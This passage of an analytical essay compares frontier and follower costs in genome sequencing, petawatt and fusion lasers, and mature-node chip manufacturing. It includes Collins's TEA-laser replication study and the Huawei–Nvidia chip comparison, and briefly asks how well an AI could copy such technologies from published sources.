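- Roche set a price of $2,400 for a run on its Axelios 1, as Omics! Omics!'s *Roche Axelios1 Run Pricing* (2026) reported in March. A run produces 16 genomes, so each costs $150. In September CNAG (2026), a Spanish sequencing centre, announced that it had installed Roche's machine in Barcelona.

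These prices mainly cover reagents, the chemicals and other supplies that a run uses up. They are not comparable with NHGRI's $525, which also includes labour, overheads and a share of the machine. Some also depend on assumptions about use, such as Roche's assumption that a laboratory uses each sensor chip 20 times. Competition can lower prices without any technical progress, because they include the seller's profit.

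The machines are still expensive. VITARI costs $689,000, and Ultima Genomics lists its UG200 series at $850,000 to $1.25 million. If a laboratory spreads the price of the $1.25 million model over three years, as NHGRI does, the machine adds about $42 to the cost of each genome at 10,000 genomes a year. At 500 genomes a year, it adds about $833, many times the advertised price of the reagents.

A smaller machine is cheaper to buy, but each genome costs far more. Illumina's iSeq 100 costs $19,900, but the reagents for one human genome cost about $35,000, according to albertvilella's *Next-Generation-Sequencing.v1.3.22*, an independent price table. The machine could produce only about six genomes a year. A small laboratory can get a much lower price by sending its samples to someone who owns a large machine. In August 2026 Human Longevity (2026) offered the public what it called a clinical-grade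 genome for $599. That is ten times Ultima's advertised price, but the customer needs no equipment.

Some evidence also comes from users. Between August and October 2025, a university laboratory sequenced about 900 human samples on an older Ultima machine. University of Minnesota Genomics Center's *Ultima UG100 WGS* describes the cost as equal to that of a genotyping array, a simpler test that checks only selected positions in the genome.

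The cheapest genomes may differ in quality from the others. Illumina (2025) reported that Ultima measured the accuracy of that older machine on a set of positions that excluded 4.2% of the genome, and that Illumina's own machine made far fewer errors when tested on the full set. Illumina has an obvious interest in this comparison, but differences in quality do affect the price. For $395, including all supplies and analysis, Illumina also sells a genome that shows which variants lie on the same copy of a chromosome.

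### Where the frontier went

As ordinary genomes became cheap, researchers moved the frontier in two directions, towards more complete genomes and towards much larger numbers of them.

The Human Genome Project's finished sequence still had gaps, mostly in highly repetitive regions. In 2022 the international Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium published the first complete sequence of a human genome, adding nearly 200 million bases. The consortium used newer machines that read thousands of bases at a time, so a single read could span many of the repeats. It also chose cells with two almost identical copies of each chromosome, which made the sequence easier to assemble. Many laboratories shared the work, and its total cost is hard to establish.

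The cost of long reads is better known. Biocompare's *Next Generation Sequencing Technology Update* reports that sequencing a human genome costs about $1,000 on Revio, a machine made by Pacific Biosciences (PacBio). A complete genome costs more because it usually also needs extra analysis and even longer reads from a second type of machine. Wetterstrand and LoTempio doubt that anyone will produce a single cost curve for genomes sequenced with several technologies.

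Long-read sequencing is already becoming routine. Alexander Hoischen, who leads a rare-disease group at Radboud University in the Netherlands, told Omics! Omics! (*ASHG Notebook*, 2026) that the group sequences about 5,000 genomes a year on five Revios and keeps a sixth mainly for research and development. He expects new chemistry to double that number in 2027 without new machines, and wants to reach 25,000 a year within three years. He is counting on a faster machine from PacBio to get there, because he would otherwise need ten more Revios. The group has already found a mutation that Sanger sequencing had missed. Short reads are still better for some samples, such as preserved tumour tissue, where the DNA is in small pieces.

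The other frontier is sequencing genomes on a large scale. UK Biobank, a research project with samples and health records from half a million volunteers, released almost all of their genomes in 2023. The sequencing cost about £200 million (roughly $250 million), or £400 per genome. In 2003, when a second genome would have cost $50 million, the same project would have cost $25 trillion, more than twice that year's American GDP.

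Whether frontier costs rose depends on the starting point. A project costing $250 million is five times as expensive as the hypothetical second genome of 2003, but at most half as expensive as the first genome, which cost at least $500 million. Sequencing therefore does not show the clear rise in frontier costs seen in accelerators. The budget of NHGRI's sequencing centres fell from $199 million in 2002 to $60 million in 2019, while their yearly output rose about 120,000-fold.

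One reason may be that a large sequencing project is easy to divide. Half a million genomes cost roughly half a million times as much as one, so a is close to 1, and funders can spread the work over many machines and several years. They can also stop at 100,000 genomes and still have useful data, whereas a collider with only a fifth of its tunnel would be useless.

The £200 million paid only for the sequencing. UK Biobank had already spent years recruiting its volunteers, collecting their blood and following their health, and each new study can use the same material. In October 2026 Ultima Genomics (2026) announced that UK Biobank and the company IMU Biosciences would use 80,000 of the biobank's blood samples to study the immune system one cell at a time.

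## What do lasers show?

A price per genome makes sense because most customers of a sequencing laboratory want much the same product, but laser buyers want different things. Some need a lot of energy in each pulse, measured in joules. Others need high *peak power*, roughly the pulse's energy divided by its duration. For a factory that cuts steel, average power over hours of work matters most.

A laser can hold the record on one measure and not on another. In 1996 the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California produced the first petawatt (million billion watt) pulse in a $10 million project. The pulse had more than twice the peak power that Livermore's $3.5 billion National Ignition Facility (NIF) used in its best fusion experiment, but NIF delivered about 3,500 times as much energy.

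### How to amplify a pulse without wrecking the amplifier

*Petawatt Laser Systems*, by Waxer, Bromage and Kruschwitz, reports that laser peak power rose little in the two decades before 1985. Intense light damages the glass that amplifies it. The light also bends inwards in the glass, which makes the beam narrower and more destructive. Builders could spread the light over a wider beam, but that took larger and more expensive glass.

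In 1985 Donna Strickland and Gérard Mourou demonstrated a way round this, *chirped pulse amplification*. In a typical system it works as follows:

1. A small laser makes a weak, very short pulse. Any pulse this short contains a range of colours.
2. A pair of gratings (surfaces with fine parallel grooves) sends the colours along paths of different lengths. Red comes out first and blue last, so the pulse is now thousands of times longer and its peak power thousands of times lower.
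3. The long pulse goes through the amplifier and gains energy without becoming intense enough to do damage.
4. A second pair of gratings gives red the longer path. Blue catches up, and the pulse is short again. Mirrors then steer it through a vacuum to the target.

Livermore's record pulse carried about 580 joules in 490 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a nanosecond), according to Laser Focus World's *Livermore Petawatt laser sets new pulsed-power record*. If the same energy passes through the glass over a nanosecond, its power is about 0.6 terawatts, 2,000 times less than after compression. Without stretching, the beam would need 2,000 times the area to keep the intensity in the glass as low.

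The $10 million price is misleading, though, because the Livermore team started with one of the ten beams of Nova, a large fusion laser that the laboratory already owned, and added the equipment for short pulses. Anyone without such a laser would have had to build at least one beam first. Laser Focus World (1995) reported that in an early test the modified beam reached 125 terawatts, slightly more than Nova's ten beams together normally produced. Livermore dismantled Nova in 1999 to make room for NIF, and for some years the United States had no petawatt laser.

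Most later builders didn't copy the Livermore machine. Laser Focus World's *A proliferation of petawatt lasers* distinguishes high-energy glass lasers from titanium-sapphire crystal lasers, which make shorter pulses. A crystal laser can reach a petawatt by delivering 30 joules in 30 femtoseconds, using about a twentieth of the energy in Livermore's pulse. The National Academies note that a laser's cost tends to follow its pulse energy rather than its peak power, so the crystal design is much cheaper.

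Universities can now buy petawatt systems from companies such as Thales and Amplitude, but the sellers rarely publish prices. One public figure is the $16 million federal grant that the University of Michigan used to build ZEUS, a laser that has exceeded two petawatts. After adjusting for inflation, that is less than Livermore's $10 million, and ZEUS did not require an existing laser like Nova. But a physicist who needs 580 joules as well as a petawatt gets little of this saving.

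The record for laser power has meanwhile risen to 10 petawatts, at a centre in Romania that cost roughly €300 million, including buildings and other equipment. *NSF OPAL* describes an American design with two 25-petawatt beams. The review *Petawatt and exawatt class lasers worldwide* (2019) reported that 100-petawatt lasers were under construction.

### Cheaper watts from diodes

A laser diode is a small semiconductor chip that turns electric current directly into laser light. Robert Hall's team at General Electric made one in 1962. Laser Focus World's *The power of brilliance* describes how laser diodes later spread into optical storage, communication networks and industry.

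The price series with the steepest fall comes from the manufacturer nLight. PowerLight Technologies' *FALLING LASER PRICES 2018* (2018) summarises it as a 2,000-fold fall since the mid-1990s, or a halving about every two years. The series tracks price per unit of brightness, which depends on how tightly a beam can focus as well as on its power, and the price per watt fell less.

Mass production explains part of the fall in cost. Laser Focus World's *Battle heats up between bars and single-emitter diodes* estimates that the laser company IPG made more than 300,000 high-power diodes in 2005. IPG spread the fixed costs of its factory over all of them. IPG claimed a cost as low as $6 per watt, which probably covered only materials and labour.

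The power from each high-power diode package had been growing by 15 to 17% a year, and Laser Focus World expected the price of the most powerful packages to fall by perhaps 5% a year. Together these would cut the price per watt by almost a fifth each year, mostly by getting more light out of each package rather than by making it more cheaply. The largest volumes were in DVD players and laser pointers, which use much weaker diodes. So the learning curve for high-power diodes depended on their own fairly small market and whatever carried over from consumer electronics.

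High-power diodes now drive the lasers that cut and weld metal in factories. Fusion would need them to be far cheaper. Photonics Spectra's *How to Drive Diode Laser Costs to One Cent per Watt* (2026) argues that cutting the cost this far will take both higher production volume and better technology. A white paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024) takes the more optimistic view that diodes with nearly the right performance are already on the market and that the main obstacle is production volume.

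### Ignition, so far in one place

NIF fires 192 laser beams into a small metal cylinder, producing X-rays that crush a capsule of hydrogen fuel until it fuses. In December 2022 the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target and the fuel released 3.15. This was the first *ignition*, meaning that fusion released more energy than the laser had delivered to the target, though NIF drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid to fire the laser.

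The record has since nearly tripled with the same laser, without the cost of building a second NIF. A new capsule design gave 5.0 megajoules in February 2025. On 7 April the NIF team tried the design again and got 8.6 megajoules. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) attributes the improvement to a better-made target and better delivery of the laser light.

In February 2026, *National Ignition Facility Update*, by the facility's director, Brunton (2026), reported that delays in maintenance funding had led to heavy damage to the final optics of the National Ignition Facility (NIF). His team had reduced the maximum laser energy to 1.9 megajoules, too little to repeat the record shot as fired, and hoped to return to 2.05 megajoules from the summer. An upgrade to 2.6 megajoules should bring fusion yields above 30 megajoules, but not before 2032. As of April 2026, no other facility had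 achieved ignition, according to NNSA (2026), the American agency that funds NIF. Ignition therefore has a frontier cost, but no one has yet observed the cost of reproducing it outside NIF.

Several companies want to change that. The table shows what two of them plan and what they had built by late 2026.

| Machine | Company | Laser energy per shot | Planned date | State in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
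| Phoenix | Xcimer | just over 1 kilojoule | 2026 | Running since June |
| Anvil | Xcimer | 200 kilojoules | 2028 | Planned |
| Vulcan | Xcimer | 4 megajoules, later up to 12 | Early 2030s | Planned |
| Thunderwall prototype | Inertia | 10 kilojoules | 2029 | Design complete |
| Pilot power plant | Inertia | about 10 megajoules | Construction from 2030 | Planned |

Xcimer uses electron beams to power a gas laser, so it does not need cheap diodes. According to Nuclear News' *Xcimer raises $100 million to invest in inertial fusion laser tech* (2024), the company raised the money that year and promised a cost per joule more than 30 times lower than NIF's. Its target is now under $100 per joule, according to Nuclear News' *DOE approves Xcimer’s laser fusion power plant design* (2026). NIF cost about $1,700 per joule, including buildings. At $100 per joule, Vulcan's laser would cost $400 million,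 but Phoenix has only about one four-thousandth of Vulcan's energy, so it provides little evidence of whether the company can hit that price.

Inertia has raised $450 million, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and plans to use diodes. By July 2026 it had built laboratories for making and measuring fuel targets, according to Energy Digital's *Inertia unveils new headquarters, accelerating the path to commercial fusion energy*, but it had not built the laser. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美新創固態雷射定案 每秒發射10次攻核融合商用* (2026) reports that the long-term plan is for nearly 1,000 lasers, each firing ten times a second at 10% efficiency, and a plant that at first supplies 50 megawatts to the grid.

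Running at full rate, all those lasers would consume about 1,000 megawatts, twenty times what the plant is meant to sell. With turbines that turn 40% of the heat into electricity, each shot would have to release about 260 megajoules, thirty times NIF's record.

The cost of these lasers depends heavily on the price of diodes. If the diodes must supply four times the energy of the laser's output in flashes of 250 microseconds, the length Crump used in tests of diodes for fusion, each laser needs 160 million watts of diodes. At one dollar per watt, the diodes for 1,000 lasers would cost $160 billion, and at one cent, $1.6 billion. Latitude Media (2026) reports that Inertia needs billions more in any case. The companies plan to reproduce ignition cheaply and to go far beyond it, but they have yet to fire a laser large enough to try.

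### Copying the TEA laser

In *The TEA Set*, the best-known study of copying a laser, Collins (1974) set out to learn how laboratories with no experience of building a TEA laser managed to make one. Money was not the obstacle, since the equipment cost between £500 and £2,000. Someone who had already built the simplest kind could make another in a few days.

TEA stands for "transversely excited atmospheric". In the late 1960s many laboratories wanted to get more power from carbon dioxide lasers by raising the gas pressure, but the electric discharge that powers the laser tended to collapse into an arc, like a small lightning bolt. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, solved this by sending the discharge across the tube instead of along it, in pulses too short for an arc to form. Origin had a working laser in 1968, but military secrecy delayed its announcement until 1970.

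In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built or were building the laser. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using only written sources, including unpublished reports, although several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. The contact also had to be someone who had built a laser. Two attempts failed when the contacts had all the details but had never built one.

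Scientists caused some of the trouble deliberately. A member of Origin told Collins that a published article was "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Scientists at competing universities let visitors in and answered their questions, but withheld information the visitors had not thought to ask for.

Often, though, the builders did not know which details mattered. An Origin scientist realised only from experience that another laboratory's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which everyone had thought unimportant. For one version of the laser, the source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One British laboratory found this impossible. Another filed the electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers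 worked. Collins thought that better cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 in this case. Another British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run and gave up.

### A copyist that has read everything

A person or an AI who read the whole literature might do better where builders held details back, because different laboratories may hide different things and a thorough reader can compare their papers. Reading helps less with the transformer, because nobody knew the relevant details and so nobody had written them down. Theory may not have filled the gap either, since one of the laser's developers told Collins that he had four theories of how it worked and that they contradicted each other.

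Someone copying a laser in a workshop can learn by trial and error. The banister rail was cheap, and it settled a question about precision that the equations had only confused. Grimbledon, Collins's name for a British defence laboratory, and a French laboratory were at most six months behind Origin with the more advanced version of the laser, so both were close to inventing it independently. I think this makes the study weaker evidence against a capable AI's chances than it first appears, at least for a £2,000 device, since trial and error on something like NIF would cost far more.

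Collins also makes a more philosophical claim, that all knowledge rests partly on rules that may be impossible to write down. His example is algebra. Pupils know that x means the same in chalk as in ink, and he argues that even a list of every past use of x could not guide its use in future. According to Taber's (2013) review of a later book, Collins locates much of this knowledge in society and holds that machines lack it. Language models are a problem for this view, because they learned algebra largely from past uses of x and are now very good at it. But this shows only that a machine can learn unwritten rules from text that contains enough examples of people following them, and the early papers on the TEA laser contained too few.

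The study is small, and Collins called the field atypical because it was new and few of its skills had yet become part of a physicist's training. He also mentions a later article with scale drawings and part numbers. An American laboratory that decided to follow it began by telephoning the authors.

A more practical reply comes from Collins's own paper, which describes how one of the British laboratories failed to build a TEA laser and bought one. Two Canadian companies had licensed the design, and the inventors gave them engineering drawings and continuing advice. Personal contact still took place, but with each manufacturer instead of each user. A customer has to know how to run the laser, which is much easier than knowing why its electrodes work. Petawatt lasers can now be bought too, as can laser diodes, whose users need to know almost nothing about growing semiconductor crystals.

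This works only for things that somebody sells, and they still need maintenance. Brunton reported that every replacement of an optics module at NIF so far had needed engineers to come in outside normal hours to fix problems. Nobody sold the large gas lasers that Xcimer wanted. The US Naval Research Laboratory had kept the country's last two running, and Xcimer Energy (2026) describes four years of rebuilding supply chains and "recruiting many of the last engineers with direct experience in these systems". If Xcimer had started ten years later, it might have found fewer of these engineers to hire.

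## What do older chip processes show?

Like laser diodes, computer chips are easy to use even for people who don't know how to make them. The newest chips come from some of the world's most expensive factories, while older factories make chips that cost very little.

A *process node* is a generation of chip-making technology. It consists of the machines, materials and hundreds of steps a factory uses to print transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's calculations, on a silicon disc called a wafer. The name of a node, such as 28 nanometres (nm), once gave the size of a feature on the chip but is now mostly a label. A smaller number means a newer process with smaller transistors. *Mature nodes* are older processes still in volume production, usually 28 nm and above. Newer processes and many mature ones use 12-inch wafers, and some of the oldest use 8-inch wafers.

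Most companies that design chips don't own a factory. They order their chips from a *foundry*, which manufactures other companies' designs. The largest foundry is TSMC in Taiwan.

### A new factory for each generation

Rock's law holds that the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years. The American chip industry's trade association put that cost at about $7 billion in 2017. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* gives $20 to $30 billion now, so the cost has doubled every four to six years since then. Building such a factory takes several years, according to Fortune (2026).

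Smaller transistors need more steps and more precise tools, including the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns. Few companies can still afford to make the smallest ones. GlobalFoundries stopped pursuing the newest processes after reaching 14 nm, leaving only TSMC, Samsung and Intel at the leading edge.

Customers pay for the factories through wafer prices. TSMC doesn't publish its prices, but Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes* lists the figures that circulate in the industry.

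| Process | Reported price per wafer | Year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90 nm | $2,000 | 2004 |
| 40 nm | $2,600 | 2008 |
| 28 nm | $3,000 | 2014 |
| 7 nm | $10,000 | 2018 |
| 5 nm | $16,000 | 2020 |
| 3 nm | $18,000 to $20,000 | 2022 |
| 2 nm | $30,000 | 2025 |

The price of a wafer made with the newest process rose tenfold between 28 nm and 2 nm, or about 23% a year. Prices for a given process can also rise after its launch. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) cites a report that 3 nm wafers were selling for $25,000 to $27,000 by October 2025, making 2 nm wafers only 10 to 20% more expensive.

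### After the machines are paid for

Part of the difference in price comes from how companies account for their factories. TSMC spreads the cost of equipment evenly over five years and the cost of buildings over ten. Once those periods end, neither adds to the recorded cost of a wafer. *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices* (Jones, 2020) reports that the cost of making a wafer falls by more than half once the equipment is fully written off.

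Here is an example with invented numbers. A factory has $16 billion of equipment and a $4 billion building, and makes 600,000 wafers a year. Materials, labour, power and maintenance cost $4,000 per wafer.

| Years of operation | Equipment and building, per wafer | Total cost per wafer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 5 | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| 6 to 10 | $667 | $4,667 |
| 11 onwards | $0 | $4,000 |

Jones notes that foundries keep part of this saving, so their profit margins are higher on old processes than on new ones.

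The owner of the old factory can make money at any price above $4,000, but a newcomer who built the same factory today would need a price of about $10,000 during the first five years. Old factories can therefore keep prices too low for anyone to build a replacement. Customers benefit as long as the old factories can fill their orders. If demand exceeds their capacity, prices can rise substantially before a new factory would be profitable.

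### The cost of a first chip

Before a foundry can make a new chip, somebody has to design it, test the design and pay for the masks that carry its pattern. 雷锋网's *The total cost of a TSMC 5nm chip exceeds 2,900 yuan?* (2020) cites estimates by the market research firm IBS that a 28 nm design costs $62.9 million and a 5 nm design costs $476 million. The design cost per chip depends on how many chips the designer sells.

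| Chips made | Design cost per chip at 28 nm | Design cost per chip at 5 nm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | $6,290 | $47,600 |
| 5 million | $13 | $95 |

The 5 nm figure is probably too high. Semiconductor Engineering suggests a figure closer to $280 million and quotes Siemens director Isadore Katz, who points out that companies adapt an existing architecture and sell a family of chips based on it. Even at $280 million, the 5 nm design costs more than four times the 28 nm estimate, which may also be inflated. An older process is therefore often the sensible choice for a chip that will sell in small numbers, even if the newer one would make each copy more cheaply.

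Someone who can use an existing chip avoids both this cost and the wait for a new chip. *Defying Moore*, a study of AI chips on older processes, gives about 18 months as the typical time from writing a design to getting a chip running.

### Per wafer, per transistor, per calculation

A 28 nm wafer costs a tenth as much as a 2 nm wafer but holds far fewer transistors. To compare nodes fairly, Khan and Mann's *AI Chips* (2020), a report for the Washington research centre CSET, estimated the cost of making the same imaginary AI chip at each node. The chip had 90.7 billion transistors. These are their estimates of what a foundry would charge in 2020:

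| Process | Price per wafer | Price per chip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16/12 nm | $3,984 | $331 |
| 10 nm | $5,992 | $274 |
| 7 nm | $9,346 | $233 |
| 5 nm | $16,988 | $238 |

The first and last rows show the same chip made at 5 nm and at 16 nm. At 5 nm, the chip covers 610 square millimetres and about 71 fit on a wafer, so each costs $16,988 ÷ 71.4, or $238. At 16 nm, the same transistors cover about 3,600 square millimetres and only 12 chips fit on a wafer. The 5 nm wafer costs more than four times as much, but each chip costs 28% less. Manufacturers also could not make the 16 nm chip in one piece, because the largest possible piece is about 850 square millimetres. They would have to split it into at least five pieces and connect them, at extra cost.

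Jones, whose company sold rival cost models, thought these wafer prices were too low at 90 nm and too high at 5 nm. He criticised the CSET method for assuming the same profit margin at every node, which would cause errors in this direction because margins are higher on old processes. If he is right, the newer processes were even better value than they appear in the table.

The saving per transistor has since become small or disappeared. In the estimates that *Defying Moore* uses, the cost of a transistor halves between 12 nm and 3 nm, but the last step, from 5 nm to 3 nm, contributes only 4%. Tom's Hardware reports a chart from Google in which the cost per transistor has not fallen since 28 nm. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* estimates that it is now rising at 2 nm and beyond. These sources disagree about when the fall ended, but on Google's figures a 28 nm transistor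 is about as cheap as any. In 2019 Eben Upton of Raspberry Pi, which makes very cheap computers, called 28 nm the "value node" for this reason and expected to stay there. The Raspberry Pi 5 later moved to a smaller node for better performance.

Newer transistors are also faster and use less electricity, so price per transistor is a poor guide to price per calculation. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's 2016 P100 with the recent GB300. After inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much but does about 200 times the work, so each calculation costs about 37 times less, not counting electricity. Better chip design and better processes both contributed to this drop.

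Old chips are even less cost-effective once electricity is counted. *Why AI Chips Matter* (Khan, 2020) estimates that chips made with state-of-the-art processes are at least 10 times as cost-effective over three years as similar chips made with old ones. Buteau summarises a 2026 paper by Wenqiang Lu that repeats an estimate of about 33 times, and warns that the number depends heavily on assumptions about the chip, its use and the price of power.

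The 5 nm chip above costs $426, including design, packaging and testing. If it draws 300 watts all year and electricity costs 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, running it for three years costs about $550. According to 雷锋网, the energy efficiency of chips has doubled about every 2.6 years since 2000. TSMC's 28 nm process is about nine years older than its 5 nm process, so at that rate 28 nm chips would use about 11 times as much electricity for the same work, or $6,070 worth. Even if the old chips were free, running them for three years would cost six times as much as buying and running the new one.

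However, few buyers can get an AI chip for what it costs to make. Nvidia's B300 sells for roughly $40,000. If it draws 1.4 kilowatts, its electricity costs about $2,600 over three years. Free older chips that needed 11 times the power would use about $28,000 of electricity, which is less than the price of the B300. But they would also need 15.4 kilowatts of power supply and cooling. At a rough figure of $10 per watt for a new data centre, that would cost $154,000. So old chips make sense for heavy calculation mainly when the chips, the building and the power connection already exist and nobody has a better use for them.

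Many chips do very little computation. A chip that runs a pump or reads a temperature sensor uses so little electricity that a newer process would save almost none. For these uses, an older process can be the cheapest choice by any measure.

### Old capacity gets more expensive

As recently as October 2025, TSMC's older factories did not have enough work, so the company was reportedly considering special prices for customers who ordered old chips along with new ones. Prices began to rise in 2026.

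TSMC and Samsung had been cutting 8-inch production to concentrate on newer processes and packaging. TrendForce's *Mature-Node Prices May Rebound in 2026* (2026) reported in April that UMC, Vanguard, Powerchip and China's Nexchip were planning price increases of up to 10% or more. The firm thought market-wide increases unlikely, because weak sales of consumer electronics might leave some foundries with idle production lines.

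This forecast was out of date within three months. TrendForce's *AI Component Capacity Squeeze and Foundry Output Cuts* (2026) reported on 30 June that 8-inch prices had risen across the board between the first and second quarters, by 5 to 15% on average. The ten largest foundries were using 88% of their 8-inch capacity, and TrendForce expected 90% in the second half of the year. Prices for some 12-inch mature processes were beginning to rise by 5 to 10%. According to Taiwanese media reports summarised by TechNode, TSMC has since told several customers that it will charge them more for mature nodes from January 2027, by varying amounts.

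Demand from AI is a large part of the reason. An AI server contains many chips besides its processors, and most of those don't need small transistors:

- Power chips, which convert and regulate the electricity for the processors, often come from 8-inch lines.
- Interposers, the sheets of silicon wiring that connect a processor to its memory, use 65 and 55 nm processes.
- FPGAs, chips that customers can rewire after buying them, use 40 and 28 nm.
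- Optical parts that carry data between machines take up more of the same capacity.

Foundries earn more from these products than from display drivers and camera sensors, so they are moving production lines to them. TrendForce reports that customers for some of the displaced chips are switching to Chinese foundries. TSMC has also moved capacity from mature processes to advanced ones, where it cannot meet demand. Through both shifts, spending on frontier AI makes old technology more expensive for other buyers.

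In the cost formula, b has turned negative for some of these products, at least for now. The price increases are small compared with the differences between nodes. A 28 nm wafer that rose from $3,000 to $3,300 would still cost a ninth as much as a 2 nm wafer. The increases may not last, since TrendForce found many customers trying to postpone them because of weak consumer demand.

Availability may matter more than price. A buyer can probably still get a few hundred wafers made with an old process. But someone who suddenly wanted to double the world's output of an old type of chip would find about a tenth of the 8-inch capacity unused, and would have to outbid existing customers or wait for new factories. Anyone planning to use established capacity, including an AI, has to consider how much of it others already use.

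### Can more chips make up for worse ones?

In 2026, Epoch AI compared Nvidia with Huawei, a Chinese company that is trying to compete with it using an older chip process. American export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so Huawei relies increasingly on the Chinese foundry SMIC. SMIC's best process in mass production is 7 nm, which is much newer than a mature node but behind TSMC. It fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips.

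| | Huawei | Nvidia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip | Ascend 950DT | B300 |
| 4-bit calculations per second | 2 million billion | 13.5 million billion |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 terabytes per second | 8 terabytes per second |
| Approximate price | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| AI chips of all types, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| The same output in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. The chip counts and Huawei's price are estimates. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and most of them are much weaker, so it produces less than 4% as much computing power.

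It is also hard to compensate for an older process with bigger chips, because the chance that a piece of silicon has no defects falls exponentially with its area. If a process leaves 0.2 defects per square centimetre (an invented figure), 26% of 665-square-millimetre pieces have no defects, compared with 45% of 400-square-millimetre pieces. Huawei's previous chip used two pieces of about 665 square millimetres each, and the Ascend 950 uses two of about 400. Huawei can still sell some of the pieces with defects. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, report that it sorts both processors and memory by quality and sells the weaker parts together.

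How much the weaker chip matters depends on the work. *Defying Moore* divides a program's running time into a share r_c limited by calculation, a share r_b limited by memory bandwidth and a share r_l limited by delays. If a new chip speeds these up by s_c, s_b and s_l, the whole program runs faster by

speedup = 1 / (r_c/s_c + r_b/s_b + r_l/s_l)

The B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the Ascend 950DT at calculation and twice as fast at moving data. For a program that spends half its time on each when run on the Ascend, the formula gives an overall speedup of 1/(0.5/6.75 + 0.5/2), or about 3.1. For a program limited only by memory bandwidth, two Ascend chips should in theory match one B300, at about the same total price.

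*Defying Moore* uses the formula to argue that old processes are better than people think. Moving from 12 nm to 3 nm speeds up calculation by 14.5 times, but in its model the whole program runs at most 2.9 times faster, because memory bandwidth stays the same. That limit would rise to 6.2 times if calculation took up 90% of the time on the old chip and memory the rest. The paper's argument also assumes that the maker of the old chip can buy memory as good as everyone else's, which Huawei can't.

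Huawei compensates for weaker chips mainly by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 Ascend 910C chips, while Nvidia's NVL72 joins 72 Blackwell chips. Each Ascend has about a third of the performance of a Blackwell, but the Huawei system has almost twice the computing power, according to Global Neighbours. It also draws about four times as much power, according to a 2025 estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis, so each calculation takes roughly twice as much electricity. This is a reasonable trade-off for China, which has plenty of electricity.

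The same approach works less well for a whole data centre. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia had the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s in November 2026, used 170 megawatts for its computers and had cost $6.4 billion. The world's largest AI data centre already had about that capacity in August 2024. According to Epoch AI, the largest site's capacity has since doubled every seven months, and on that trend it would now be about 14 times Horinger's.

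Epoch AI expects Horinger to have 141,000 H100-equivalents and 351 megawatts of power by early 2028, at a total cost of $13.3 billion. Most of the extra power would go to a building of Ascend 950 chips. That building would use about 3.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with 2.1 for the site today. The comparison may be unfair to the new chips, because H100-equivalents are based on peak computing speed and don't account for memory.

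### Serving users, training models

Extra chips help most when the work divides into independent parts. An AI service answers many users at once, and different chips can handle different users. Many large models also contain separate "experts" and use only a few of them for each piece of text. Spreading the experts across more chips leaves fewer on each, so weaker chips with less memory can run a large model together.

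The Chinese AI company DeepSeek is doing this commercially, running its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend 950 chips for a substantial share of its users, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In a two-hour sample, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens (pieces of words). The first token of an answer typically appeared after 277 milliseconds, and the model then generated about 138 tokens a second for each answer.

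These are good speeds, but 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports that the system had already processed and stored 97.2% of the input. At full load, a chip handled 929,600 input tokens a second including the stored ones, and 26,030 without them. DeepSeek estimated that this earned about 118 yuan (roughly $16) per chip per hour at its off-peak prices. At that rate, a $20,000 chip would bring in its purchase price in under two months of full load, before running costs, so older technology is good enough to support a business doing this kind of work.

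Training a new model is harder, because thousands of chips have to keep exchanging results. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, may have done better since, as it says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim.

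Part of the difficulty is software, which can improve. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's programming tools are still years behind Nvidia's, but Shan and Patel call the Huawei ecosystem "already mature and well developed". In September 2026 DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its programming tools. If Shan and Patel are right, DeepSeek will probably run mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028 or even 2027.

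Communication between chips is a harder limit to overcome. In Nvidia's 72-chip system, all the chips can send data to each other at full speed at the same time. Huawei planned to start shipping a system with up to 8,192 chips in late 2026, but it cannot guarantee this at that size. Messages between distant chips pass through several shared links, which can get congested. Programmers can reduce congestion by keeping most of the traffic between neighbouring chips, if the program allows it. Adding chips also doesn't speed up a calculation in which every step needs the result of the one before. A language model writes each token of an answer after the previous one, so a thousand chips can serve many more users than ten but cannot write one answer a hundred times faster.

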